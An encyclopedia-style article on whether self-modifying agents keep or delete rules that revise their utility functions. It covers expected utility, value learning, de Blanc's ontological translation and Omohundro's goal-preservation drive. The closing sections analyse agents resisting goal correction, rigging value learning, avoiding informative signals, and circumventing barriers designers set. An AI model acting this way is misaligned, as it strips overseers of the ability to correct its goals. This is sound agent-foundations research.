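# Goal preservation under self-modification: whether self-improving agents keep or remove the rules that revise their utility functions

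## Utility functions, and agents that revise their own

An agent engages in goal preservation when it acts so that its later versions will pursue its present goals. The topic belongs to decision theory, which studies how choices should fit with beliefs and preferences, and to agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that uses mathematical models of agents. An agent here is anything that picks actions to get results, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Most of the theory takes the agent's goal as fixed. Some designers, though, want agents that revise what they value as they get new information. If such an agent were capable enough, it might find a way to edit its own code and delete the part that makes these revisions. The dispute is over whether it would delete that part, and what kind of agent would remain if it did.

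### Outcomes, utilities and the expected-utility theorem

An outcome is one way things can turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. When the agent chooses between certain outcomes, only the order of the numbers matters, but order is not enough when the agent has to gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One coin flip leads to an outcome numbered 2 or 4, and another leads to an outcome numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. If the best outcome is renumbered from 5 to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second flip's average rises to 5 and it now looks better.

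So the gaps between the numbers have to mean something, and lotteries supply the meaning. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff more than Bangkok and Bangkok more than Amsterdam, and suppose she would just as soon have Bangkok for certain as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok has to sit at 3/4. (Set them at 1 and 5 instead and Bangkok lands on 4. The starting point and the unit are arbitrary, while the relative sizes of the gaps are not.) The expected utility of a lottery *L* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

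$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

Why should anyone rank gambles by this average? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 by working backwards from preferences. They wrote down four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
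- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent faces each of them with the same probability *p*, and the same third prospect C otherwise.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

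Each axiom has its critics. Completeness seems doubtful when an agent must compare very different options, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. An agent that likes B at least as well as A and C at least as well as B, but strictly prefers A to C, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back. Critics of continuity may find it absurd that the axiom implies people would accept some tiny risk of death for ten dollars, but people take such a risk when they cross the street to pick up a banknote.

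The economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous counterexample, which is to independence. Offered either 2,400 dollars for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain money. Offered either a 34% chance of 2,400 dollars or a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, many of the same people take the chance of 2,500 dollars. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars removed from each option, so by independence people's preference should not change. No utility function over the sums of money reproduces both choices.

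Two features of the theorem matter for agents that revise their goals. First, its utility function describes the agent's preferences, and the proof does not require the numbers to be stored anywhere inside the agent. AI designers often use "utility function" to mean an actual piece of code, and changing that code does not necessarily change the best overall description of what the agent does. Second, the axioms constrain a single ranking of lotteries and place no limits on how that ranking changes over time. An agent could satisfy all four axioms on Monday with one utility function and on Tuesday with another, and the theorem would hold on each day.

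### Changing one's mind and changing one's goal

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory extended the result to cases where the agent isn't given the probabilities. He kept beliefs, which are about states of the world that the agent cannot control, strictly apart from desires, which are about outcomes. The Encyclopedia's example is a walk with or without an umbrella. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10, a soaking 0, and any walk with the umbrella 6. At a 20% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 8, which is better than taking it. If the forecast rises to 70%, that expected utility drops to 3, and taking the umbrella is better. The walker behaves differently because her beliefs have changed, but her utility function is the same.

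Suppose instead that the forecast stays at 70% and she comes to enjoy the rain, so that a soaking is now worth 8. Leaving the umbrella at home then scores 8.6. This time her utility function has changed. A neighbour who saw her leave without the umbrella could not tell whether she had heard a better forecast or started to enjoy the rain.

A third notion, the policy, applies to both kinds of change. A policy is a complete rule for what the agent does after every possible history, where a history is the whole sequence of the agent's past actions and observations. Learning does not by itself change a policy, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out for Q-learning in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Q-learning is a standard algorithm by which a program learns from reward which action to take in each situation. Its responses change as it learns, but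 it follows one policy throughout, because the rule specified from the start how it would respond after any given experience.

The same holds for an agent that revises its goal on schedule. A *revision patch* is a rule, added to an agent, that recomputes the agent's utility function when information comes in. An agent that runs its patch exactly as written is still following its original policy, even though the utility function in its memory changes from day to day.

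### Why build an agent that revises its goal

The simplest reason to build an agent that revises its utility function is that its designers do not know the right goal. In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain describe what they call the classical picture, in which someone types a fixed utility function into the source code, such as the number of paperclips in existence, and the system picks actions that it expects to score well. They object that people cannot supply the equation for what humans value, and that the functions people do propose would typically lead to catastrophe if a competent enough system pursued them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by Nate Soares, warns that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and that the program may capture its makers' intentions badly. These problems make it appealing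 to build a machine that starts out unsure of its goal and learns it. According to *value learning*, a page on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that designers give an agent uncertainty over many utility functions instead of a single one.

Another reason is that the agent's concepts will change. Designers state a goal in terms of a particular model of the world, which a learning agent may later replace. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no atoms as such, so the old utility function has nothing to apply to until a person or a rule translates it into the new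 model's terms.

De Blanc tested one such rule on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to be at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five. His program searched for the mapping between the two models that best preserved their predictions about movement and sight. The best of ten runs mapped each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one and split the middle position about evenly between the two old interior positions. Under the translated utility function, the right-hand end is worth 1 and everywhere else is worth 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and requires too much computation for large models. One could avoid translation by defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs, which never change format, as Marcus Hutter did for his theoretical agent AIXI. De Blanc rejects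 this because designers care about the world, and the inputs are only a proxy for it.

Finally, the designers may want to correct a mistake. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* lists this as one way the memory holding a utility function might be rewritten, along with accidents and tampering by the agent itself. This case differs from that of the ignorant designers because an agent built to be unsure of its goal can take into account the news that it was wrong, while an agent given a definite goal that its designers later want to change may be unable to.

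A patch that revises an agent's utility function can be one of two kinds. A *learning patch* treats new information as evidence about a fixed goal that the agent does not yet fully know. A *replacement patch* swaps one goal for another, where the first goal gives no reason for the swap. Translating a goal into new concepts could be either kind, depending on whether the old goal, properly understood, already favoured that translation. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes two ways to model an agent that acquires values, which roughly match the two patches. The agent can update a probability distribution over possible values, or one can view it as a series of agents, each using new information to settle the values of its successor. Armstrong also explains that neither is quite like learning facts, because an agent that is learning values already has some,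 and these affect how willing it is to take on new ones.

### Self-modification

An agent self-modifies when it changes its own future policy or utility function, either directly or by building a successor. Everitt and colleagues formalize the direct kind by expanding what counts as an action. At every step, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and the policy that will determine its next choice. In a second version of the model, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. The agent can remain unmodified by choosing its current policy or utility function again. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise defines a self-rewriting agent as a "self-modifying policy function".

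Rewriting a policy and rewriting a utility function overlap almost entirely as forms of self-modification. For any policy, one can write a utility function that gives maximum utility when the latest action agrees with the policy and none otherwise, so whatever an agent could achieve by rewriting its policy it could also achieve by rewriting its utility function. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock as a case of self-modification. They also include the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Their model deliberately lets the agent make any change to itself at any moment, which no real system can do.

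For an agent with a revision patch, then, running the patch is not self-modification in the policy sense. Deleting the patch is.

### Tea or coffee

In a small example, an agent receives a signal before choosing whether to make ten cups of tea or ten cups of coffee. Each cup of the right drink earns one point, and each cup of the other drink earns none.

Under the learning patch, the agent's goal is to make whichever drink is wanted. At the start it gives each drink a probability of 0.5 of being the one wanted, and the signal is right with probability 0.9. Ten cups of either drink therefore start with a score of 5. If the signal is "tea", the agent's probability that tea is wanted rises to 0.9, and the patch rescores ten cups of tea at 9 and ten cups of coffee at 1.

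In the replacement patch example, the agent starts out valuing only tea. The signal is a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the goal stays the same, and if it lands tails, the patch changes the goal to coffee. The toss carries no information about which drink anyone wants.

| | Learning patch | Replacement patch |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before the signal | tea 5, coffee 5 | tea 10, coffee 0 |
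| After "tea", or heads | tea 9, coffee 1 | tea 10, coffee 0 |
| After "coffee", or tails | tea 1, coffee 9 | tea 0, coffee 10 |

Both agents make tea half the time and coffee half the time, so an observer who saw only the signal and the drinks could not tell which patch an agent had. The example is a milder version of one by Armstrong, in which an agent is split 50–50 between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and may ask which value is right before it acts. Here both drinks come in tens, so neither goal is easier to satisfy.

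An agent's behaviour has expected-utility form if all of its choices, at all times, maximise the probability-weighted average of one fixed utility function. The scores in the table change under both patches, but they are entries in the agent's memory, so a change in them does not by itself rule out expected-utility form for either agent.

If the agent can rewrite itself before the signal arrives, the question is whether it will keep the patch or remove it, and whether removing it would leave a pure maximiser of expected utility. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will generally protect their present goals, since a goal is more likely to be reached if the agent's later versions still pursue it. Much depends on which utility function the agent uses to evaluate the future. A future in which the tea-lover has become a coffee-lover and made ten cups of coffee is worth 0 by its present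 function and 10 by the function it would have by then. Skalse and Shovelain pose this choice between present and later function for any agent whose goal changes over time, and Heinisch adds an agent that judges everything by the last function it will ever have.

The remaining question is when an agent would serve its current goals by choosing what to observe. An agent that cannot delete its patch, or would rather not, may still control some of the information it receives. It might look at the coin or leave it under the cup, and it might listen to the signal or start boiling water before the signal comes.

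## When a revised utility function still fits expected utility theory

Under the learning patch, the agent's score for ten cups of tea starts at 5 and then moves to 9 or to 1, depending on the signal. A single utility function lies behind all three numbers. Call it $U$. It depends on which drink the agent makes and on which drink is the right one, and it equals 10 when the two match and 0 when they don't. The agent doesn't know which drink is right, so it has to work with the average of $U$ given what it has seen so far:

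$$u_e(o) = E[\,U(o) \mid e\,]$$

Here $e$ is the evidence, $o$ is what the agent makes, and $u_e$ is the utility function in the agent's memory after it has seen $e$. The right-hand side is the conditional expectation of $U$, which is its average weighted by the agent's probabilities after updating on $e$. A revision patch passes the *conditional-expectation test* if one fixed $U$ satisfies this equation for every piece of evidence the agent might receive.

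An agent whose patch passes the test is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, and the proof takes one line. Let $\pi$ be a policy and $\pi(e)$ the drink it prescribes after evidence $e$. Then

$$E[\,U \mid \pi\,] = \sum_e P(e)\,E[\,U(\pi(e)) \mid e\,] = \sum_e P(e)\,u_e(\pi(e))$$

The first step is the law of iterated expectations: to average $U$ overall, one can average it within each possible signal and then average the results. What the agent does after "tea" affects only the "tea" term of the sum. So if the agent picks the drink with the highest $u_e$ after each signal, it also follows the policy with the highest average of $U$. In the example, each signal arrives half the time and following it scores 9 either way, so the policy scores 9. Always making tea averages 5, as does always making coffee, and doing the opposite of the signal averages 1. (When the agent's earlier actions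 affect which evidence arrives, the same reasoning works backwards from the last choice to the first.)

Scores under such a patch can change a lot and then change back. Suppose a second signal arrives, also right with probability 0.9 and independent of the first given the right drink. Ten cups of tea score about 9.88 after two "tea" signals, but return to 5 after "tea" and then "coffee". After one "tea" signal, the agent expects the next signal to agree with probability 0.82, so the expected score for ten cups of tea is 0.82 × 9.88 + 0.18 × 5, or about 9, which is the same as their current score.

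### Mixtures of candidate goals

A value-learning agent is uncertain between several candidate utility functions, so it seems to have many goals, but it can have just one. Armstrong has the agent choose the action

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{w} P(w \mid e, a) \left( \sum_{u} u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w) \right)$$

where $w$ is a world, $u$ is a candidate function, and $C(u)$ is the fact that $u$ is the correct one. The bracket contains neither the evidence $e$ nor the action $a$. Once the designers have fixed the candidates and their weights in each world, the bracket is simply a number for each world, which is to say a utility function. All the learning happens outside it, in the probabilities of the worlds. The program doesn't have to store the candidates separately, as long as it can calculate or estimate the weighted sum. Nor do the weights have to end up at 0 or 1. An agent could know everything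 about its world and still be unsure which candidate is correct, and it would then maximise a permanent compromise between them.

A small error in the formula breaks this. Armstrong points out that people often replace $P(C(u) \mid w)$, the weight in a given world, with $P(C(u) \mid e, a)$, the weight given what the agent knows when it chooses. In his example, the agent is split evenly between one cake and three deaths. With the weights attached to worlds, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Not asking is worth 1.5, because the agent then causes three deaths and counts them at half weight. With the weights frozen at one half, the agent also gives half weight to the cake it would bake after hearing "cake" and the deaths it would cause after hearing "death". Asking is now worth only 1, so the agent doesn't ask. Its beliefs are the same in both calculations, but in the second it scores its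 later choices by weights it knows it will no longer have.

### Why the replacement patch fails

Under the replacement patch, the tea-lover's goal switches to coffee if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the agent can compare making tea however the coin lands with making tea on heads and coffee on tails. Its present function scores the first plan at 10 and the second at 5, so it prefers to make tea either way. If the coin then lands tails, its new function scores coffee at 10 and tea at 0, so it makes coffee.

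Suppose that a single function $U$ were behind both the preference and the choice. To give it every chance, let $U$ depend on the coin as well as on the drink. The preference before the toss requires

$$\tfrac12 U(\text{tea, heads}) + \tfrac12 U(\text{tea, tails}) > \tfrac12 U(\text{tea, heads}) + \tfrac12 U(\text{coffee, tails})$$

The heads terms are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves $U(\text{tea, tails}) > U(\text{coffee, tails})$. Choosing coffee after tails requires the reverse, so no such $U$ exists. Letting $U$ depend on the coin doesn't help because both inequalities compare outcomes when the coin lands tails.

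A ranking that the agent never acts on does not count against it, however. If the agent has nothing to decide before the toss, all it ever does is make tea after heads and coffee after tails, and a function that gives 10 for exactly that fits its behaviour perfectly. The patch breaks expected-utility form only when the agent has some relevant choice to make beforehand. Suppose the drinks machine has a lock that forces it to pour tea, and the lock holds nine times in ten. The agent uses the lock, since by its present function this raises its prospects from 5 to 9.5. If the lock fails and the coin lands tails, the agent makes coffee. One run can now contain both of the choices that no single $U$ can explain. (If the lock holds, the agent would pay after tails to have it off again, so someone who charged for both services would have a money pump.)

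The proof also assumes that, before the toss, the agent judges plans by the function it has then. An agent that judged them by the function it was going to have would score tea throughout at 5 and the switching plan at 10, so it would leave the lock alone and there would be no conflict. But such an agent never had tea as its goal. It has been maximising a function on which the right drink is whichever one the coin picks, so the toss gives it information, as the signal does.

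### Why matching averages are not enough

The replacement patch fails a quick check that compares an outcome's score before the toss with its average score afterwards. Ten cups of tea score 10 before the toss but average 5 afterwards. The learning patch passes because the average of 9 and 1 is 5, the same as the starting score. Every patch that passes the conditional-expectation test also passes this check, since averaging $E[\,U(o) \mid e\,]$ over the possible evidence gives $E[\,U(o)\,]$.

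Armstrong calls the condition on the candidate functions' weights "conservation of expected ethics". It requires that no action open to the agent change the expected probability that a given candidate is correct. He models it on the fact that if an agent updates its ordinary beliefs by the rules of probability, its expected future probability for any hypothesis equals its present probability, even when it is sure that the evidence will raise or lower that probability. He also relates this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which is roughly that someone who knows what her future probabilities will be should have those probabilities now.

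The check is necessary, but a patch can pass it and still fail the full test. Suppose the agent starts with an even mix of the two goals, so that ten cups of either drink score 5. The patch then uses a fair coin to pick one drink for the agent to value at 10 and sets the other to 0. Each drink still averages 5, so the patch passes the check. The patch writes the same numbers into memory whether or not the agent counts the coin as evidence about which drink matters, but its value to the agent in advance differs. If the agent counts the coin as evidence, it expects to make the right drink every time, and keeping the patch is worth 10. If it doesn't, ten cups of either drink are worth 5 to it however the coin lands, and keeping the patch is worth 5.

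A patch worth 5 stops being harmless when the agent has a third option, such as a tray with six cups of each drink, even though the agent would get 5 without the patch too. The even mix scores the tray at 6, so before the toss, an agent that doesn't count the coin as evidence prefers always serving the tray to serving ten cups of whichever drink the coin picks. After the toss, ten cups of the chosen drink score 10 and the tray still scores 6, so the agent abandons the tray. No $U$ can explain this, because it would have to rate the tray higher on average across heads and tails but lower in each case. An agent that counts the coin as evidence avoids this problem because it scores the plan of following the coin at 10 and the tray at 6 from the beginning.

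Over many tosses, following the coin yields an average of five cups of tea and five of coffee, while the tray yields six of each every time. *A fungibility theorem*, a forum post about agents with several values, describes a rational agent as one that maximises a weighted sum of its values, with constant, non-negative weights. It treats the agent's decisions as the choice of one policy for life. If the two values are tea and coffee, any such weights favour the tray, unless both are zero, because the tray has more of each.

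So the averages leave out how the agent connects the evidence with the goal. Armstrong's stronger condition restores the connection by requiring the averages to match given any fact $h$:

$$E[\,P(C(u) \mid h, a)\,] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

Let $h$ be "the coin lands heads". An agent that counts the coin as evidence already gives tea a probability of 1 given heads, which is the value the patch sets, so the condition holds. An agent that doesn't count the coin as evidence gives tea a probability of one half given heads, and the patch raises it to 1.

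In Armstrong's own example, the agent is still split between cakes and deaths. It can make three of whichever is easy or one of the other, and it will learn which is easy before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy option, which is worth 1.5 on average. Suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the correct value is the hard one. It would then make one of the correct thing, for a utility of 1, so it would rather not be told. The statement treats cakes and deaths alike, and the expected probability of each stays at one half. But *given that cakes are easy*, the probability that cakes are correct would fall from one half to 0, which violates the stronger condition. An agent that satisfied the condition would already believe that the easy option was wrong, and would gain nothing by refusing to listen. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to design such an agent, and that the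 condition may be too strong to be useful if it has to hold for every fact.

The probabilities alone do not determine whether a coin toss is evidence about what matters. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) defines value learners as agents that can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided that their designers supply an idea of what constitutes evidence about it. The designers therefore decide which patches are learning patches for their agent when they specify what counts as evidence, which could include a coin toss.

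### The need for a common scale

Every sum so far adds scores from different utility functions, which makes sense only if the functions share a scale. The expected-utility theorem does not provide one, because under it the zero and unit of each function can be chosen arbitrarily.

Suppose the designers of the learning patch give one point for each cup of tea when tea is right, and 100 points for each cup of coffee when coffee is right. Each candidate function on its own still ranks everything as it did before, but ten cups of coffee are now worth 1,000 points if coffee is right. After a "tea" signal, the agent scores ten cups of tea at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and ten cups of coffee at 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so it makes coffee. It makes coffee whatever the signal is. Armstrong's results also depend on the scale. His uncertain agent prefers three deaths to one cake because he gives one point for each death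 and each cake. If a cake were worth four points, the agent would bake the cake instead.

Changing the scale of the scores doesn't affect what the agent chooses after it receives the signal. If the patch wrote 90 and 10 into memory after "tea" instead of 9 and 1, the agent would still make tea. The scale matters when the agent has to decide before the signal, such as whether to buy better tea leaves or better coffee beans, because the scores after each signal then enter the same sum. Adding a constant to the scores after only one signal can matter as well. If the patch added 100 points to every score after "coffee", the agent would still respond to each signal with the same drink. But if it judged the future by its later scores and could influence the signal, it would try to make the signal "coffee". This is a simple case of rigging, which means steering a learning process towards a goal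 that is easier to satisfy.

An agent can put its candidate utility functions on a common scale if its preferences cover cases in which the right goal varies. For example, if it is indifferent between ten cups of tea in a world where tea is right and ten cups of coffee in a world where coffee is right, the two outcomes have the same utility. Its preferences over lotteries between such cases determine the other utilities. If the designers write the candidate functions separately or collect them from different people, no such preferences exist, and someone has to choose the scale.

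Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, builds a machine's utility function out of the values of many humans. He concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's valuations together, but argues that a powerful machine has to combine them somehow, since otherwise one person would become a dictator. He limits each person's valuations to between 0 and 1 and averages them, by analogy with one person, one vote. He defends this as a fair way to settle disagreements, and adds that averaging over many people filters out some of the inconsistency in how individuals assign values.

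Setting every function to the same range makes each function's unit depend on extreme outcomes that may never be available. Rescaling the two drink functions to run from 0 to 1, with ten cups at the top of each, gives them equal weight. But adding a reservoir of 10,000 cups of tea to the list of conceivable outcomes lowers the value of ten cups of tea to 0.001, while ten cups of coffee stay at 1. The agent will then make coffee even after a "tea" signal, although the reservoir is not one of its available options.

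### Whether every policy maximises something

One objection to the impossibility proof is that every policy maximises some utility function, even if only the one Everitt and colleagues use, which rewards the agent for following the policy. Daniel Dewey used a similar function to show that any agent can take the form of a utility maximiser. Armstrong grants in a footnote that one can model any decision-making agent as maximising a function, though perhaps a very complicated one. The tea-lover with the coin, for example, maximises a function that gives 1 point to an agent that tries the lock and then, if the lock fails, makes tea on heads and coffee on tails.

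The objection avoids the proof by changing what counts as an outcome. The proof relied on cancelling "tea on heads" from both sides. If an outcome includes everything the agent did on the way, then tea on heads after trying the lock and tea on heads after leaving it alone are different outcomes, so they no longer cancel. Hibbard generalizes this to the independence axiom, which is about pairs of lotteries that have an outcome in common. When outcomes are whole histories of actions and observations, two different actions can never lead to the same history, so the lotteries the agent chooses between share no outcomes. An agent that breaks the axiom can still decide what to do. Hibbard starts from a complete and transitive ranking of histories, gives each history a number, and uses the averages of those numbers to define the agent's preferences between lotteries.

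Having expected-utility form is therefore trivial unless we restrict what $U$ may depend on. In the drinks examples, $U$ may depend only on the drinks the agent makes, which drink is right, and how the signals and coins turn out. It may not depend on the agent's policy, its patches, or the steps that led it to make the drink. With this restriction, the heads terms do cancel, and some agents, including the tea-lover, do not have expected-utility form.

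Everitt and colleagues use a weaker restriction. Their utility functions can depend on the agent's actions in the world and on what it observes, but not on the record of its self-modifications. This means they can't prevent dangerous rewrites with a utility function that punishes self-modification. They prefer not to use one because some rewrites are useful, such as one that makes the agent faster and leaves its behaviour essentially the same, and it may be hard to write a function that permits only those. Their restriction excludes a function that rewards the agent for deleting a patch as such, but it allows the function that rewards obedience to a policy for ordinary actions, since that function depends only on actions and observations. The restriction is enough for the proof to work if the tea-lover protects its goal by trying to delete its patch and the attempt can fail unnoticed. It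 isn't enough if the tea-lover uses a lock on the drinks machine instead, because trying the lock is an action in the world.

One objection to the stronger restriction is that it begs the question, because agents can care about how they reach an outcome, as people do. Someone who has promised to abide by a coin toss may want to keep her word, whichever drink she would otherwise have liked. An agent with this goal does have expected-utility form, provided that abiding by the toss is part of the outcome. But it would behave differently from the tea-lover, because it would have no reason to use the lock. The obedience function can accommodate the lock only because its author already knows the whole policy and copies it into the function. The function doesn't help predict what the agent would do in a situation that the policy's description left out, whereas knowing that the agent wants tea does.

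### When the agent's model of the world changes

In all of these cases the agent can describe the same outcomes before and after the evidence arrives, but an agent that replaces its model of the world may not be able to. De Blanc's corridor example, in which four positions turn out to be five, gives a detailed translation between the old model and the new one.

De Blanc assumes that each model has a finite number of hidden states, here the positions in the corridor. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives an observation with probabilities that depend on the new state. Tables of probabilities can therefore describe the whole model. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and one table $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state.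 The possible actions and observations stay the same when the model changes. In the corridor, the agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither.

The translation then goes as follows.

1. Take a map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones. The map is probabilistic, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.
2. Take a second map in the other direction. De Blanc writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.
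3. Check how well each model can stand in for the other. Start from a position in the five-cell model, translate it into the four-cell model, apply the four-cell rule for moving right, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the five-cell rule gives directly. Do the same in the opposite direction, for every action, and compare the predicted observations too.
4. Add up all the errors and search for the pair of maps that makes the total as small as possible.
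5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states to which $\phi$ sends it.

De Blanc measures the errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which is zero when the two are identical. With the subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the total is

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

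(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in front of each of the two observation terms, which gives the tables the wrong dimensions to multiply. This version follows his description in words.) The total is meant to depend only on the structure of the two models, not the labels on their states. The map should match models with identical structures exactly, and models with nearly identical structures almost exactly. De Blanc expects the two models to be similar because both are models of the same reality.

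His program started from random maps and improved them by small steps. It got stuck in several different places, and the best map it found was this:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is the agent's new utility function, which still favours the right-hand end. The result is harder to judge if the agent had instead wanted to stand in old cell 3. Its new function would then be the third row, which gives 1 to the fourth cell and about a half to the third. This is roughly what the designers wanted if they meant "next to the right-hand end", but the agent will stand in the wrong place if they meant "third from the left". The old utility function fits both descriptions equally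 well, and the map determines where the agent stands without any information about which one the designers meant.

De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds better when starting from the old model, whose two interior cells are each recovered with a probability of about 0.85. The new model's middle cell is recovered with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise nearly always becomes one of its neighbours.

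In practice, de Blanc expects programmers to give the agent a family of possible models and to translate the utility function into all of them before switching it on. The agent then has one complete utility function, and learning which model is true is like receiving any other evidence. The conditional-expectation test applies as it did to the tea signal. The case is difficult when the true model is one that nobody included in the family.

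The test cannot be applied to such a model, because it compares the revised score of an outcome with the expected value of $U$ for the same outcome. If the old function covers only positions in a four-cell corridor and the new one only positions in a five-cell corridor, they have no outcomes in common. The impossibility proof does not apply either, since it needs a pair of outcomes that the agent ranks one way before the change and the other way after it. Using de Blanc's map to decide which outcomes count as the same would not solve the problem, because he computes the new function from the map, and the two functions would agree even if the map were worse. Comparing the agent's actions, which do carry over from one model to the other, helps little, because a change in behaviour could come from the agent's beliefs alone. For example, an agent that learns that the corridor is longer should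 take an extra step to reach the right-hand end.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes what can happen when an agent has no way to translate its utility function into a new model of the world. The agent in its example should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they let it consider only worlds in which atoms are the basic ingredients. When the agent meets experimental evidence for nuclear physics, the simplest explanation open to it is that a gigantic computer built from old-fashioned atoms is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It therefore tries to maximise diamond in the outer universe where it supposes this computer to be. The agent has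 expected-utility form throughout, because it never revises its utility function, but it is useless for making diamonds. According to the entry, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quarks but assigns the same utility to every universe that contains them.

An agent that revises its goal has to answer questions that the old goal left open. Once the diamond-maker knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether diamond made from carbon-14 counts, since carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares this with people asking how much to care about chimpanzees, which share some but not all human mental equipment, and concludes that carrying a goal over to new concepts can itself be a value judgement. According to Arbital, nobody has even a candidate formula for doing it. This slightly overstates the case, because de Blanc offers a procedure,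 though it needs both models as finite tables. The agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but it might first have to find them, and its concept of a programmer could have the same defect as its concept of carbon.

In Hibbard's approach, the designers specify a fixed procedure for computing utilities from whatever model the agent has learned. The agent recomputes its utility function as its model improves, and chooses its actions by the current function. That function is not guaranteed to be the conditional expectation of the one that replaces it. Hibbard recognises that the built-in updates may conflict with maximising the current function, and that the agent might then calculate that it should eliminate them.

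## Why an agent would remove a rule that changes its goals

An agent deciding whether to remove a rule that changes its goal has to evaluate futures in which it has a different goal. Steve Omohundro argues that it will evaluate them by its current goal, and will therefore try to keep that goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008), he claimed that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

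Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, argues that when an agent changes its own software, it changes everything it will do from then on. A faster algorithm will help it for the rest of its existence, while a subtle change to its goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for just as long. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that adopts the goal of burning books at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. It would then use its abilities to destroy books. Adding a goal that sounds harmless can also be a loss. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

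The argument applies to almost any goal, provided the agent can predict how a change would affect its later behaviour and evaluates the result by its present utility function. The agent doesn't have to dislike change. The argument is a prediction about how such agents behave, and it leaves open whether an agent that drops a goal is irrational.

### Keeping or removing the two patches

The tea-lover's current utility function assigns a value of 5 to keeping the replacement patch, because the coin may change its goal to coffee, and 10 to removing it. The agent would therefore give up as many as five cups of tea to remove the patch. If removing it used up three of the agent's ten tea bags, for example, the agent would still prefer seven certain cups to an even chance of ten.

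The designers might try to put the patch out of the agent's reach. Omohundro doubts that this would work for long, because a capable system would treat a barrier as one more problem to solve. He also considers giving the system an aversion to changing its own code, but the system could get round this by building another machine to run the changed program, or by adding a layer of software on top of the original code and editing only that layer. However, the agent would break a barrier only if it expected to gain more from removing the patch than it would lose in breaking the barrier. The tea-lover would give up four cups of tea to break one, but not six.

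For the agent with the learning patch, keeping the patch and following the signal is worth 9, while removing it and picking a drink blindly is worth 5. The agent would therefore give up as many as four points to stop someone else from deleting the patch. It values the patch only for its results, so it would accept any replacement that led it to make the right drink just as often.

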